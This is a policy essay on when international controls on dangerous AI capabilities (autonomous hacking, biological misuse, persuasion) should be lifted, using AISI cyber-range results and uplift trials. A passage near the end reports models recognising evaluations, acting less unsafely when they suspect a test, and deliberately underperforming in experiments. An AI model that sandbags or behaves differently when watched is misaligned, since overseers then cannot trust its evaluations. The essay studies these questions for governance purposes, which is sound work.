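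This is a good objection to a badly drafted listing, but drafters can meet it by listing each level of capability separately. One entry might cover models that can finish a 32-step network attack unaided, and another might cover models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems. The parties could then let the lower entry lapse and keep the higher one, much as Wassenaar lifted controls on slower computers.

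Levels are harder to define for AI than for computer speed. In AISI's simulation, GLM-5.2 kept up for the first 11 steps with Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier, and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. If planning was the problem, a user who supplied the plan might get the stronger capability from the weaker model.

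### When wider access means more harm

In the first table, the damage that misusers actually do rises from 10 million to 190 million dollars a year as more of them find another source. By then, most of the damage comes from people the control no longer reaches, so keeping the control would not prevent it. Total damage alone is therefore a poor guide to when to lift the control, because it makes this look like the worst time to do so.

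The objection is much stronger if a common capability attracts new misusers, because the control can then become more valuable even as it becomes easier to evade. If the number of misusers grows from 200 to 4,000 and 95 per cent of them have another source, the control still stops the other 5 per cent, or 200 people, slightly more than the 190 it stopped at the start. It would then prevent 200 million dollars of damage at a cost of 100 million.

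Whether the remaining 5 per cent matter depends on who they are. If they are teenagers who give up when a website refuses them, the control may save many small victims from fraud. If the worst damage comes from a few determined groups, those groups will probably be among the first to find another source.

Controls can also slow down lawful users who defend against attacks. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open release, called that overstated, because a criminal group can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. A fair estimate of a control's marginal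 contribution would subtract the attacks that defenders fail to stop because of it.

### Whether a developer could force a removal

A lapse rule gives developers a way to remove a control by breaking it. A company could publish the weights of a listed model, which cannot then be withdrawn, and argue that the listing should end because everyone has the capability. A company willing to break the rules may not care much whether they formally end, unless its customers are banks or governments that buy only lawful products.

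The parties could refuse to count any access that resulted from a breach. The listing would then stay in force even if it no longer stopped anyone, and lawful users would remain restricted because of one developer's breach. It would be fairer to judge the listing by its marginal contribution and punish that developer separately, for example by barring it from selling the capability for several years after the listing ends. Similarly, under CITES, a party that wants a species moved down must agree to give up its own exemption from the listing.

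Neither approach would deter a developer in a country outside the treaty. If its model made the capability widespread, the parties could keep the listing as a protest or let it lapse, but they couldn't restore the control's earlier effect.

### What to measure

Governments could test directly whether a capability is widespread enough for its listing to lapse. They could recruit novices, give half of them the controlled model and the other half 1,000 dollars to spend on anything uncontrolled, and set both groups the same harmless stand-in for the dangerous task. If 40 per cent succeed with the controlled model and 38 per cent without it, the control adds little against people of that skill. If only 5 per cent succeed without it, the capability is not yet widely available to novices, even if an open-weight model scores well on public tests. The tasks should be private, so that developers can't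 tune their models to them, and the testers should repeat the trial with experts and larger budgets.

Such a trial would show what people can do but not how many would try. To learn that, investigators need to record how often criminals use the capability, starting before an open-weight version appears, and check whether the cases come from new offenders or from people who already had access. A steep rise in new offenders would support keeping the control on the suppliers it still reaches, if the new offenders were using those suppliers. Licensing offices could also check whether the applicants they refused got the capability elsewhere. If most had it within a month, the refusals were preventing very little.

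## Whether a listing should lapse once defences have matured

A control on an AI capability prevents less harm if the people it protects can protect themselves. If hospitals can block the attacks that a hacking model makes possible, keeping the model from criminals achieves little, even if the criminals cannot get it elsewhere. On this view, a listing gives people time to build defences and should end once those defences are ready.

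In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls that time an adaptation buffer, the period between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide availability. Because equivalent models soon run on ordinary hardware, a government trying to stop the spread permanently would have to watch more and more people and machines, with less and less success. Toner would rather delay the spread a little and use the delay, for example, to help power companies improve their security or to stockpile protective equipment for a pandemic. Better forecasts would also lengthen the buffer, because defenders could start work earlier. AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models trail the leaders suggests a buffer of only four to seven months for hacking.

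*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Bernardi and colleagues, divides adaptation into ways to avoid a harmful use, defend against it and remedy the damage. For cyberattacks, prosecution can deter attackers, software updates can make an attack fail, and tested backups can limit the damage if it succeeds. Bernardi and colleagues see adaptation as a complement to controls on AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, and want resilience to be "the overarching approach to catastrophic risks".

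*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay in the same series, calls nonproliferation brittle. Nuclear controls were very costly but at least somewhat enforceable, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. The essay also argues that governments underinvest in resilience, which is a problem for anyone who wants controls to end on a fixed date. The buffer may run out before anyone has built the defences. It may then make sense to end the control because it no longer stops anyone, but the danger remains. If the defences are ready before the capability spreads, the parties can lift a control that still works, and lawful users get access sooner.

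### Whether every danger has a defence

Scher and colleagues want to halt progress towards superintelligence and do not expect society to adapt to it once it exists. Better network security or larger vaccine stocks would not meet their condition that experts agree the alignment methods work.

Toner accepts part of this. She limits her argument to misuse, because people have long dealt with the misuse of dangerous tools but have never dealt with machines more capable than themselves. She also doubts that adaptation would be enough if several new threats arrived within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

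The disagreement depends largely on whether people would survive the early failures. Companies often improve their security after an attack, but nobody can learn from a failure that kills everyone. Any rule that ends listings when defences mature could therefore exclude capabilities whose first serious failure might be irreversible. Some capabilities would be hard to classify. For example, a new virus might kill millions before a vaccine was ready, yet leave survivors who could prepare for the next one.

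### What counts as a mature defence

For the capabilities that remain, "mature" needs a definition that reviewers can check. A defence is mature if it meets four conditions:

- It exists as a product, procedure or treatment that people can use now.
- The people and organisations exposed to the danger have it in place.
- It works against current attackers, including those using the best available models.
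- It keeps pace, so that defenders can update it before better models defeat it.

Suppose a defence stops 90 per cent of attacks on hospitals that have installed it, and 60 per cent of hospitals have done so. If attackers choose hospitals at random, it stops 54 attacks in 100. If they can tell which hospitals lack it, they will attack those, and it will stop almost none. Average coverage can therefore make a defence look much better than it is.

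The speed of installing updates matters as much as coverage. If a new model defeats the defence every six months and hospitals take four months to install each update, they are protected for only two months in every six.

### Cyber attack

AISI's simulated attacks provide the best public evidence on hacking. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model was the first to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds results for a later version of the model and for a second network, Cooling Tower. Neither network had active defenders, and the models were not penalised for setting off alerts, so the tests measured capability and could not show whether any defence works.

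A third network, Zero Energy, did have defences. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into it without human help and without a route the designers planted. The run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, undefended | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 |
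| The Last Ones, undefended | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, undefended | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, undefended | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy, hardened | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy, hardened | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy, hardened | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Zero Energy simulates a company with separate systems for office work, network management and research. It has a dedicated computer for administrators and automated protection on individual machines. The models began without login details and had to recover a scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research systems. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

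The result is evidence against one set of well-designed preventive controls, but the test had large gaps. No security team was watching for intruders, and AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation. A configuration error also let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, so the test is weak evidence on whether the outer defences would have stopped them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the results did not show that a model could evade a capable security team.

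Haigh also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The NCSC wants organisations to find and fix vulnerabilities within hours, not days, but reviewers would need records of how long hospitals, councils and small firms actually take. They would have to look at the slowest organisations as well as the average.

In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) found that commercial products for monitoring individual computers also have gaps in their coverage of multi-step attacks.

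Keeping pace with new models may be the hardest condition for defences to meet. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and later models beat that trend. At that rate, if a defence took a year to install, models could complete tasks nearly six times as long by the time it was ready. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the test network, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. If specialists can misjudge their own test this badly, a treaty should require repeated tests of defences rather than accept a forecast that they will hold.

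### Biological misuse

The main evidence on biology comes from a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). About half could use language models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants attempted laboratory tasks that modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

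Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). The trial found no significant benefit, but it could easily have missed one. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 40 per cent with models and 19 per cent without. With so few successes, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked.

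These results concern only the capability of mid-2025 models. The trial did not test a defence. Participants chose materials from the laboratory's own inventory, so nobody had to persuade a company to sell them DNA. The developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off. The difficulty of the work held most participants back. That difficulty protects the public while it lasts, but it is not a mature defence, because nobody can make the work harder when better models start to make it easier.

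The trial bears on how much time governments have. Toner thought the buffer for this capability had already begun, partly because OpenAI had described its models as close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. If novices with mid-2025 models gained little, governments may have had longer than she feared. But the trial was too small to establish this, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst the most advanced models could do.

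Screening by companies that make DNA to order is a defence that governments could test directly. A company that screens compares each order with known dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is. Screening is less effective if even a few small companies don't do it. Suppose 20 companies sell DNA, and the 18 largest, with 99 per cent of sales, screen every order. A buyer whom all 18 refuse can still go to the other two. Reviewers should therefore count the suppliers willing to ship without a check, as well as measure the share of the market that screens. They would also need to take into account machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA.

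Legal backing matters as well. Toner's example of screening comes from President Biden's executive order on AI, which his successor revoked. If a listing lapsed because governments required screening, the parties would need some assurance that those governments would not drop the requirement a year later.

### Persuasion

OpenAI took persuasion off its own list in 2025. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides strong evidence that AI models have since overtaken human experts at persuasion. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In most of the experiments, participants rated a policy on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model trying to persuade them, and rated it again.

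Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. The AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

The experiments also tested two ways to reduce the AI's lead over human debaters. Coaching let 43 debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but did not significantly improve their results. Limiting the AI to messages of human length and speed removed its lead over the coached debaters. Without those limits, the AI had averaged 294 words a reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half.

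That limit is a promising but partial defence. The slowed AI was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world, who had prepared for weeks. A messaging company could enforce the limit on its own service, but someone running a downloaded model elsewhere could ignore it.

Nothing in the experiments suggests that audiences can protect themselves. When more of their partner's claims were inaccurate, participants were hardly more likely to feel that it had made things up. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

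Time reduced the AI's effect more, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later. But a campaign needs the effect to last only until polling day, and a chatbot can talk to the same voter every week. The experiments did not test whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

A treaty would also have to define the harm. Persuading someone to give to charity is not an attack, so a defence should not have to make people immune to argument. A better test would measure how many false beliefs people hold after talking to a persuasive model, and whether a defence reduces that number without stopping them from learning true things.

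### Testing defences while the control holds

If few attacks occur while a capability is listed, the control may be the reason rather than the defences, just as a trade ban may be the reason a parrot population is growing. The parties could wait for real attacks to test the defences, but those attacks might do the damage before the parties learned whether the defences worked.

Licensed testers can solve much of this problem for hacking. AISI tested the Astra models with their cyber safeguards switched off, while the public versions kept theirs. It could run similar tests against a hospital that had agreed to take part, with a security team on duty. The result would be more informative if the hospital failed than if it passed, since real attackers may have more time, more money or a human expert guiding the model.

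Biological defences are harder to test as a whole. Undercover buyers can order harmless fragments of a listed sequence, and health agencies can rehearse an outbreak, but nobody can release a dangerous virus to see whether the vaccine stockpile is large enough. The parties would have to infer the whole system's performance from tests of its parts. Researchers can run realistic trials of defences against persuasion with volunteers, although people who sign up for paid studies may differ from voters a campaign contacts unprompted.

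### When both sides use the same model

A model that finds software flaws can help either attackers or defenders, depending on who runs it first. Over two weeks, AISI staff used several leading models to search a test version of their own research platform for flaws. They found and fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. The exercise showed that the models can help defenders, but it did not show whether an attacker with the same models would still have got in.

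Suppose a network has 100 flaws, and each search has a 90 per cent chance of finding each one. A defender who searches once and fixes everything found leaves about ten flaws. An attacker with the same model will probably find nine of those, and one may be enough. If the defender searches three times and fixes everything found, the average number left falls to 0.1. But if staff have time to fix only half of what they find, about 50 flaws remain, and the attacker finds about 45. These figures assume that each search is independent. In practice, a model may keep missing the same flaws, which would help the defender, because an attacker using that model would miss them too.

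A listing that kept such a model from defenders could therefore prevent the defences from maturing, which would give the parties a reason to keep the listing. They could avoid this by granting licences to hospitals, software companies and security firms first. Some people argue that defenders with the newest models can always beat attackers with older ones. Toner thinks this may work to some extent in some cases, but wants other measures as well. In the example, more repair staff would help the defender more than a better model would.

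The balance is different for biology. A model may speed up the design of both a virus and a vaccine, but companies still have to test the vaccine, make it and deliver it to millions of people. In politics, two campaigns with equally persuasive models might partly cancel each other out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that power could then pass to the developers, who decide which positions their models can be used to argue for.

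### Findings that would settle the dispute

Researchers could obtain most of the missing evidence without lifting a control.

| Capability | Findings that would support ending the listing | Findings that would support keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | Testers with the best models repeatedly fail against a random sample of exposed organisations, which fix serious flaws within hours | Testers get past capable security teams, or only large companies can afford defences that work |
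| Biological misuse | Undercover buyers cannot get listed sequences from any supplier, and outbreak exercises show that treatments would arrive in time | Some suppliers ship without checks, and a larger trial finds that current models greatly help novices |
| Persuasion | With a tool that checks claims, people leave repeated conversations with no more false beliefs than after talking to a human | False beliefs build up over repeated conversations even when people use such tools |

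On present evidence, none of the three capabilities meets all four conditions. Cyber defence is the closest to having usable tests, but the hardened network failed in every completed Astra run, which is a reason not to end a listing for hacking at that level yet. For biology and persuasion, researchers have much better measurements of what models can do than of what would stop the harm. Nobody could run a comparable test for superintelligence without first building the system that Scher and colleagues want to prevent.

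## What evidence the removal of an AI capability should require

When governments lift the control on a dangerous AI capability, lawful users save money every year, but someone may use the capability to cause a disaster. Removal is worthwhile if the yearly chance that it causes the disaster, multiplied by the loss, is less than the yearly benefit. For illustration, if lawful users would gain 200 million dollars a year and the disaster would cost 100 billion dollars, the break-even chance would be 0.2 per cent a year, or one in 500.

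The parties should judge removal by how much it raises the chance of a disaster. If a disaster costing 100 billion dollars has a 1 per cent chance each year with the control and a 1.1 per cent chance without it, removal adds 0.1 percentage points, or an expected loss of 100 million dollars a year. The parties should then lift the control, even though the danger remains high. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating such increases in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

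The added chance also depends on how people get the capability. *CENTRY* (2026) defines AI risk as the expected harm over a set period and notes that this risk can change with the conditions of deployment. A capability might therefore pass the test when a developer offers it to vetted customers and fail when anyone can download the model.

The rule treats one loss of 100 billion dollars as no worse than 500 losses of 200 million. Many governments would disagree, because a single disaster on that scale could overwhelm hospitals or banks. If they counted it as twice as bad, the break-even chance would fall to 0.1 per cent. The rule fails for human extinction because, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out, the severity appears infinite, so even a negligible chance outweighs any benefit. The parties would have to agree directly on a tolerable chance of extinction for capabilities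 that could cause it, or exclude those capabilities from removal.

### What a record without incidents can show

A government might argue that a capability is safe because nobody has yet used it to cause a disaster. Medical researchers use the "rule of three" for a similar problem, when a drug trial finds no serious side effects. If no event occurs among *n* patients, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*, according to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*.

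The same reasoning applies to years. If the yearly chance of a disaster is *p*, the chance of *n* years in a row without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 3/*p*. The benefit in the table stays at 200 million dollars a year.

| Loss from the disaster | Break-even chance per year | Quiet years needed |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 2% | 150 |
| $100 billion | 0.2% | 1,500 |
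| $1 trillion | 0.02% | 15,000 |

A single drug trial of 1,500 patients can establish an upper limit of 0.2 per cent, because each patient is a separate observation. A treaty provides only one observation a year, and models and defences change in the meantime. After ten years without an incident, the upper limit would be about 26 per cent a year. Even if the true chance were 2 per cent a year, ten times the break-even figure, there would be an 82 per cent probability of ten years without an incident.

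Records may also show little or no harm because the control is working or because nobody looked hard enough. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thorough the search for harm was. This question is important for hacking because victims may not know whether an intruder used AI.

A record without incidents is better evidence about frequent, smaller harms than about rare, large ones. If officials had expected 50 serious intrusions a year and a thorough search found none in two years, they would have good reason to think they had overestimated that danger, but they would still know little about the risk of a 100-billion-dollar attack.

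### Evidence about how the harm would happen

The case for removal must therefore rest mainly on how an attack would work and what would stop it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends mapping each path from a hazard to a harm and then estimating its likelihood and severity.

Suppose that removal would give a hacking capability to 20 more criminal groups, and that each would attempt one major attack a year. The added chance of disaster would stay below 0.2 per cent a year only if each attempt had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one. If an attacker has to get past four independent defences, and each lets one attempt in ten through, the chance is exactly 1 in 10,000. Nobody could verify that figure from the historical record, but testers could check each defence with a few hundred attempts.

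The calculation fails if the defences share a weakness. If one stolen administrator's password gets an attacker past all four, each attempt could have up to a one in ten chance of succeeding, and 20 attempts a year would cause two disasters on average. A government that wants a capability removed should therefore have to show that its defences fail independently. Testers can examine this by attacking the defences together.

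Murray, Quarks and colleagues tried this approach on nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). For each, they estimated the number of attackers, how often each attacks, the chance of success and the damage. They first estimated the yearly loss without AI, then how much AI would add. In seven of the nine risk models, the AI systems of the time raised the expected loss.

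The estimates are too uncertain to settle a close case. Nine cybersecurity experts worked on one of the risk models, which covers a ransomware attack. They disagreed much more about the number of attackers and the damage than about the chance of success. One expert, apparently ignoring the baseline, gave a figure for attacks with AI that was a third of the baseline figure without it. For the other risk models, language models playing the part of experts supplied the estimates for attacks with AI. The two groups could be compared on the ransomware attack, where the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times higher than the language models' estimate.

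Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, but their method can still show which estimate a decision depends on. If experts disagree mainly about how many groups would attack, for example, another test of the defences won't resolve the dispute, and the parties should pay for better intelligence on criminals instead.

### Why low test scores are weak grounds for removal

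A government might also seek removal because models score badly on tests of the listed capability, which suggests that the parties overrated the danger. But a low score shows only what testers managed to get a model to do. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capability is a claim about one test set-up unless it includes details of how testers elicited that capability.

A common reason for a low score is that the testers stopped too soon. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports how models perform with larger budgets of tokens, the pieces of text they read and write. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had an 80 per cent success rate on hacking tasks that take a person about two hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same success rate on tasks that take a person about 14 hours. If a model's score is still rising when the test ends, the score is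 a lower bound on what the model can do.

On a healthcare test, however, AISI found that every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Extra computation seems to help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code. Reviewers could therefore give more weight to a low score if it had stopped rising well before the budget ran out. Even then, better software tools might raise the score after the parties had removed the control.

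A model can also fail a test for a reason unrelated to the listed capability. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial systems, though a later version sometimes did. AISI cautioned that the early failure did not necessarily show that the model was bad at industrial attacks, because it had got stuck in the network's ordinary IT systems.

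Models may also recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each developer of closed models did better than its predecessors. The researchers asked the models directly, so the results don't show how often models consider the question unprompted.

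The evidence on whether models act differently when they recognise a test is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), a study of AI systems controlling simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39 per cent of the other hazardous episodes. Yet the study found no systematic effect on outcomes, and in one episode a model concluded that it was in a simulation and carried out the hazardous instruction anyway. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites earlier work with conflicting findings.

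Most of this research concerns whether a model behaves well, while a removal decision depends on what the model can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that models have deliberately underperformed in experiments, but there is better evidence that testers stop too soon. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out" a given harmful capability.

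Underestimating a model can favour keeping a control as well as removing it. To find out what a control achieves, testers compare the listed capability with what people can do using uncontrolled models. If they give the uncontrolled models too small a budget, they will underestimate what misusers can already do and overestimate the harm the control prevents. Testers should therefore give both sides of the comparison the same generous budget.

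### What waiting is worth

Even if removal passes the break-even test, the parties may do better to wait. In *Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed why uncertainty justifies more caution about actions that do irreversible environmental damage. People can still build in an undeveloped valley later, but they cannot restore a valley they have flooded if they then learn that it was precious. Economists call the value of what people can learn by delaying an irreversible decision "quasi-option value". According to the OECD, it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

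Suppose reviewers think there is a 90 per cent chance that removing a capability is safe and a 10 per cent chance that it raises the yearly risk of the 100-billion-dollar disaster by 1 percentage point. The average increase is 0.1 percentage points, so removal passes, because its expected loss of 100 million dollars a year is less than its 200 million in benefits. But suppose a two-year study would show for certain whether removal is safe. The table compares the choices over ten years, leaving out the cost of the study.

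| Choice | Expected net benefit over ten years |
|---|---|
| Remove now, with no way back | $1,000 million |
| Study for two years, then remove if safe | $1,440 million |
| Wait two years without a study, then remove | $800 million |
| Remove now, study, and restore the control after two years if unsafe | $1,640 million |

Waiting for the study is worthwhile only because removal is irreversible. If the parties could fully restore the control, they should remove it now and study the results. If nobody does the study, waiting only deprives lawful users of two years of benefits. Even a perfect study is not worth waiting for if it takes more than about four and a half years.

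Waiting can also do irreversible harm. A patient may die before researchers can use a listed model to develop a treatment, or a hospital may suffer an attack that the model would have helped it prevent. A government that asks for a delay should therefore have to specify what the parties will learn, who will pay for the work and when it will end.

### A file for removal

No treaty or AI rule requires the file below, which combines procedures from the older regimes with recent research on AI risk. The right-hand column shows which items the parties could omit if they were only moving a capability to a lighter level of control.

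| Item | Evidence for removal | Evidence for a downgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | The harm the control still prevents, measured against stated baselines | The same |
| Deployed defences | Tests on a random sample of the people or organisations exposed | Could do without, if the remaining controls cover the gaps |
| Independent replication | A second team's own tests | Could do without, if one independent team has run the tests |
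| Declared interests | A statement from everyone who files evidence | The same |
| Trial period | Results of limited access, compared with a forecast | Could do without, because the downgrade serves as the trial |
| Trigger for return | A measurable trigger and evidence that a restored control would still work | The same |

The lighter requirements should apply only if the developer keeps the model on its own computers, because publishing the weights is as hard to reverse as removing the capability from the list.

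The estimate of marginal contribution depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers don't consistently say whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that total risk can rise unnoticed when baselines shift.

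Suppose two developers with equally dangerous models ask for permission to publish them. Each assumes that the other's model will be available anyway, so each estimates that its own adds almost no risk. Publishing both could still raise the yearly chance of disaster by a percentage point. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* points out that some company policies already allow similar reasoning about competitors' models.

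The file should instead estimate what would happen if the parties lifted the control for every supplier it covers. It should also compare the total danger with a fixed baseline from before modern AI, so the parties can see whether they need other protections.

A second team can independently replicate an evaluation with only access to the existing model. If replication meant training a new model, it would be beyond most researchers, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* puts the average cost of a hacking run with 50 million tokens at about ten dollars. A thorough evaluation needs many tasks and repeated runs, but it would still cost far less than training a model.

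The second team should repeat the first team's tests and also design its own. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that changing the format of a test can shift a model's measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points. Two teams using the same format could therefore reach the same wrong result.

The treaty body could also check its reviewers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how the research team falsified three of twelve probabilities, and the reasons given for them, before sending all twelve to a cybersecurity expert for review. The parties could plant similar errors in a practice file to see whether reviewers notice them.

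Developers have a commercial interest in removal, and *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) gives this as one reason not to rely on their own evaluations. Opponents of removal can also have interests. A licensed company may want to keep competitors out, and a government may want to reserve a capability for its own security services. These interests do not make either side's evidence false, but reviewers need to know where to look for bias.

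*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) suggests that developers state expected rates of misbehaviour before release and later compare them with what users encounter. A treaty could apply the same method to misuse during the trial period. If a developer predicts that no more than 5 in 10,000 approved users will attempt a listed attack, but monitors find 20, the developer has misjudged its users, and the parties should delay removal even if every attack failed.

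That prediction could also set the threshold for returning the capability to the control list. For example, if attempts exceeded 10 in 10,000 users for three months, the snapback could close access again without a new vote.

### Autonomous network attack under the five views

A hypothetical listing for autonomous network attack covers models that can take over a well-defended company network without human help. A government asks the parties to remove the listing based on the evidence available in late 2026.

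The case for removal would be weak. The Astra models broke into AISI's hardened network in every completed run, and no second team appears to have repeated the test. A leading open-weight model had stalled on an easier network, so the control would probably still stop many misusers, although that model might have got further with a larger budget. AISI also reports that some of the latest models are at the limit of what its collection of shorter hacking tasks can measure, so the tests cannot show precisely how far apart the strongest models are.

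Suppose experts estimate that the control reduces the yearly chance of a $100 billion attack by 1 percentage point. That would prevent an expected loss of $1 billion a year, while the control costs lawful users $200 million. People who hold any of the five views would have good reason to keep it for now, though supporters of conditional relaxation might give vetted defenders access.

Eighteen months later, anyone can download a model with the same capability. Large companies have installed defences that work, but many small hospitals have not. Experts' best estimate is that removing the control would add 0.05 percentage points to the yearly chance of disaster, but their estimates range from 0.01 to 0.4, which includes the break-even figure of 0.2.

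| View | Late 2026 | Eighteen months later |
|---|---|---|
| Removal should be harder than listing | Keep | Keep, because the added chance could exceed 0.2 per cent |
| The same test should apply in both directions | Keep | Remove, because the parties would not list the capability on a best estimate of 0.05 per cent |
| Controls should expire unless renewed | Renew | Let the listing lapse, because its supporters cannot show that the added chance exceeds 0.2 per cent |
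| Lists should be reviewed on a fixed schedule | Keep until the next review | Keep until the next review, then decide on the reviewer's advice |
| Controls should be relaxed on conditions | Open access to vetted defenders | Open the developer's own service to the public, with monitoring and a trigger for return |

People reach different conclusions from the same evidence. Those who want removal to be harder would require the petitioner to rule out the worst estimate, whereas supporters of expiry would require those seeking renewal to prove that the control's benefits still justify its burdens. Supporters of a single test would instead keep the capability on the list if the listing criteria covered only how dangerous it is, because it would still meet them. A fixed schedule sets when the parties decide, but they must still choose a standard of proof.

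Conditional relaxation would have worked better in 2026 than eighteen months later, because closing the developer's service would now stop only people who cannot run the downloadable model. The trial could still measure how many users attempt attacks, which would help narrow the experts' range of estimates.

The two mistakes cost about the same in this example. If the true added chance is 0.4 per cent, removing the listing causes an expected loss of 400 million dollars a year and brings a benefit of 200 million, a net loss of 200 million. If it is 0.01 per cent, keeping the listing forgoes a net benefit of 190 million a year. The case for keeping the listing therefore depends on whether removal would be hard to reverse and whether the experts could soon narrow their range. If nobody plans to collect the missing evidence, the parties will face the same uncertainty at their next conference,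 and lawful users will have borne the cost of the delay.
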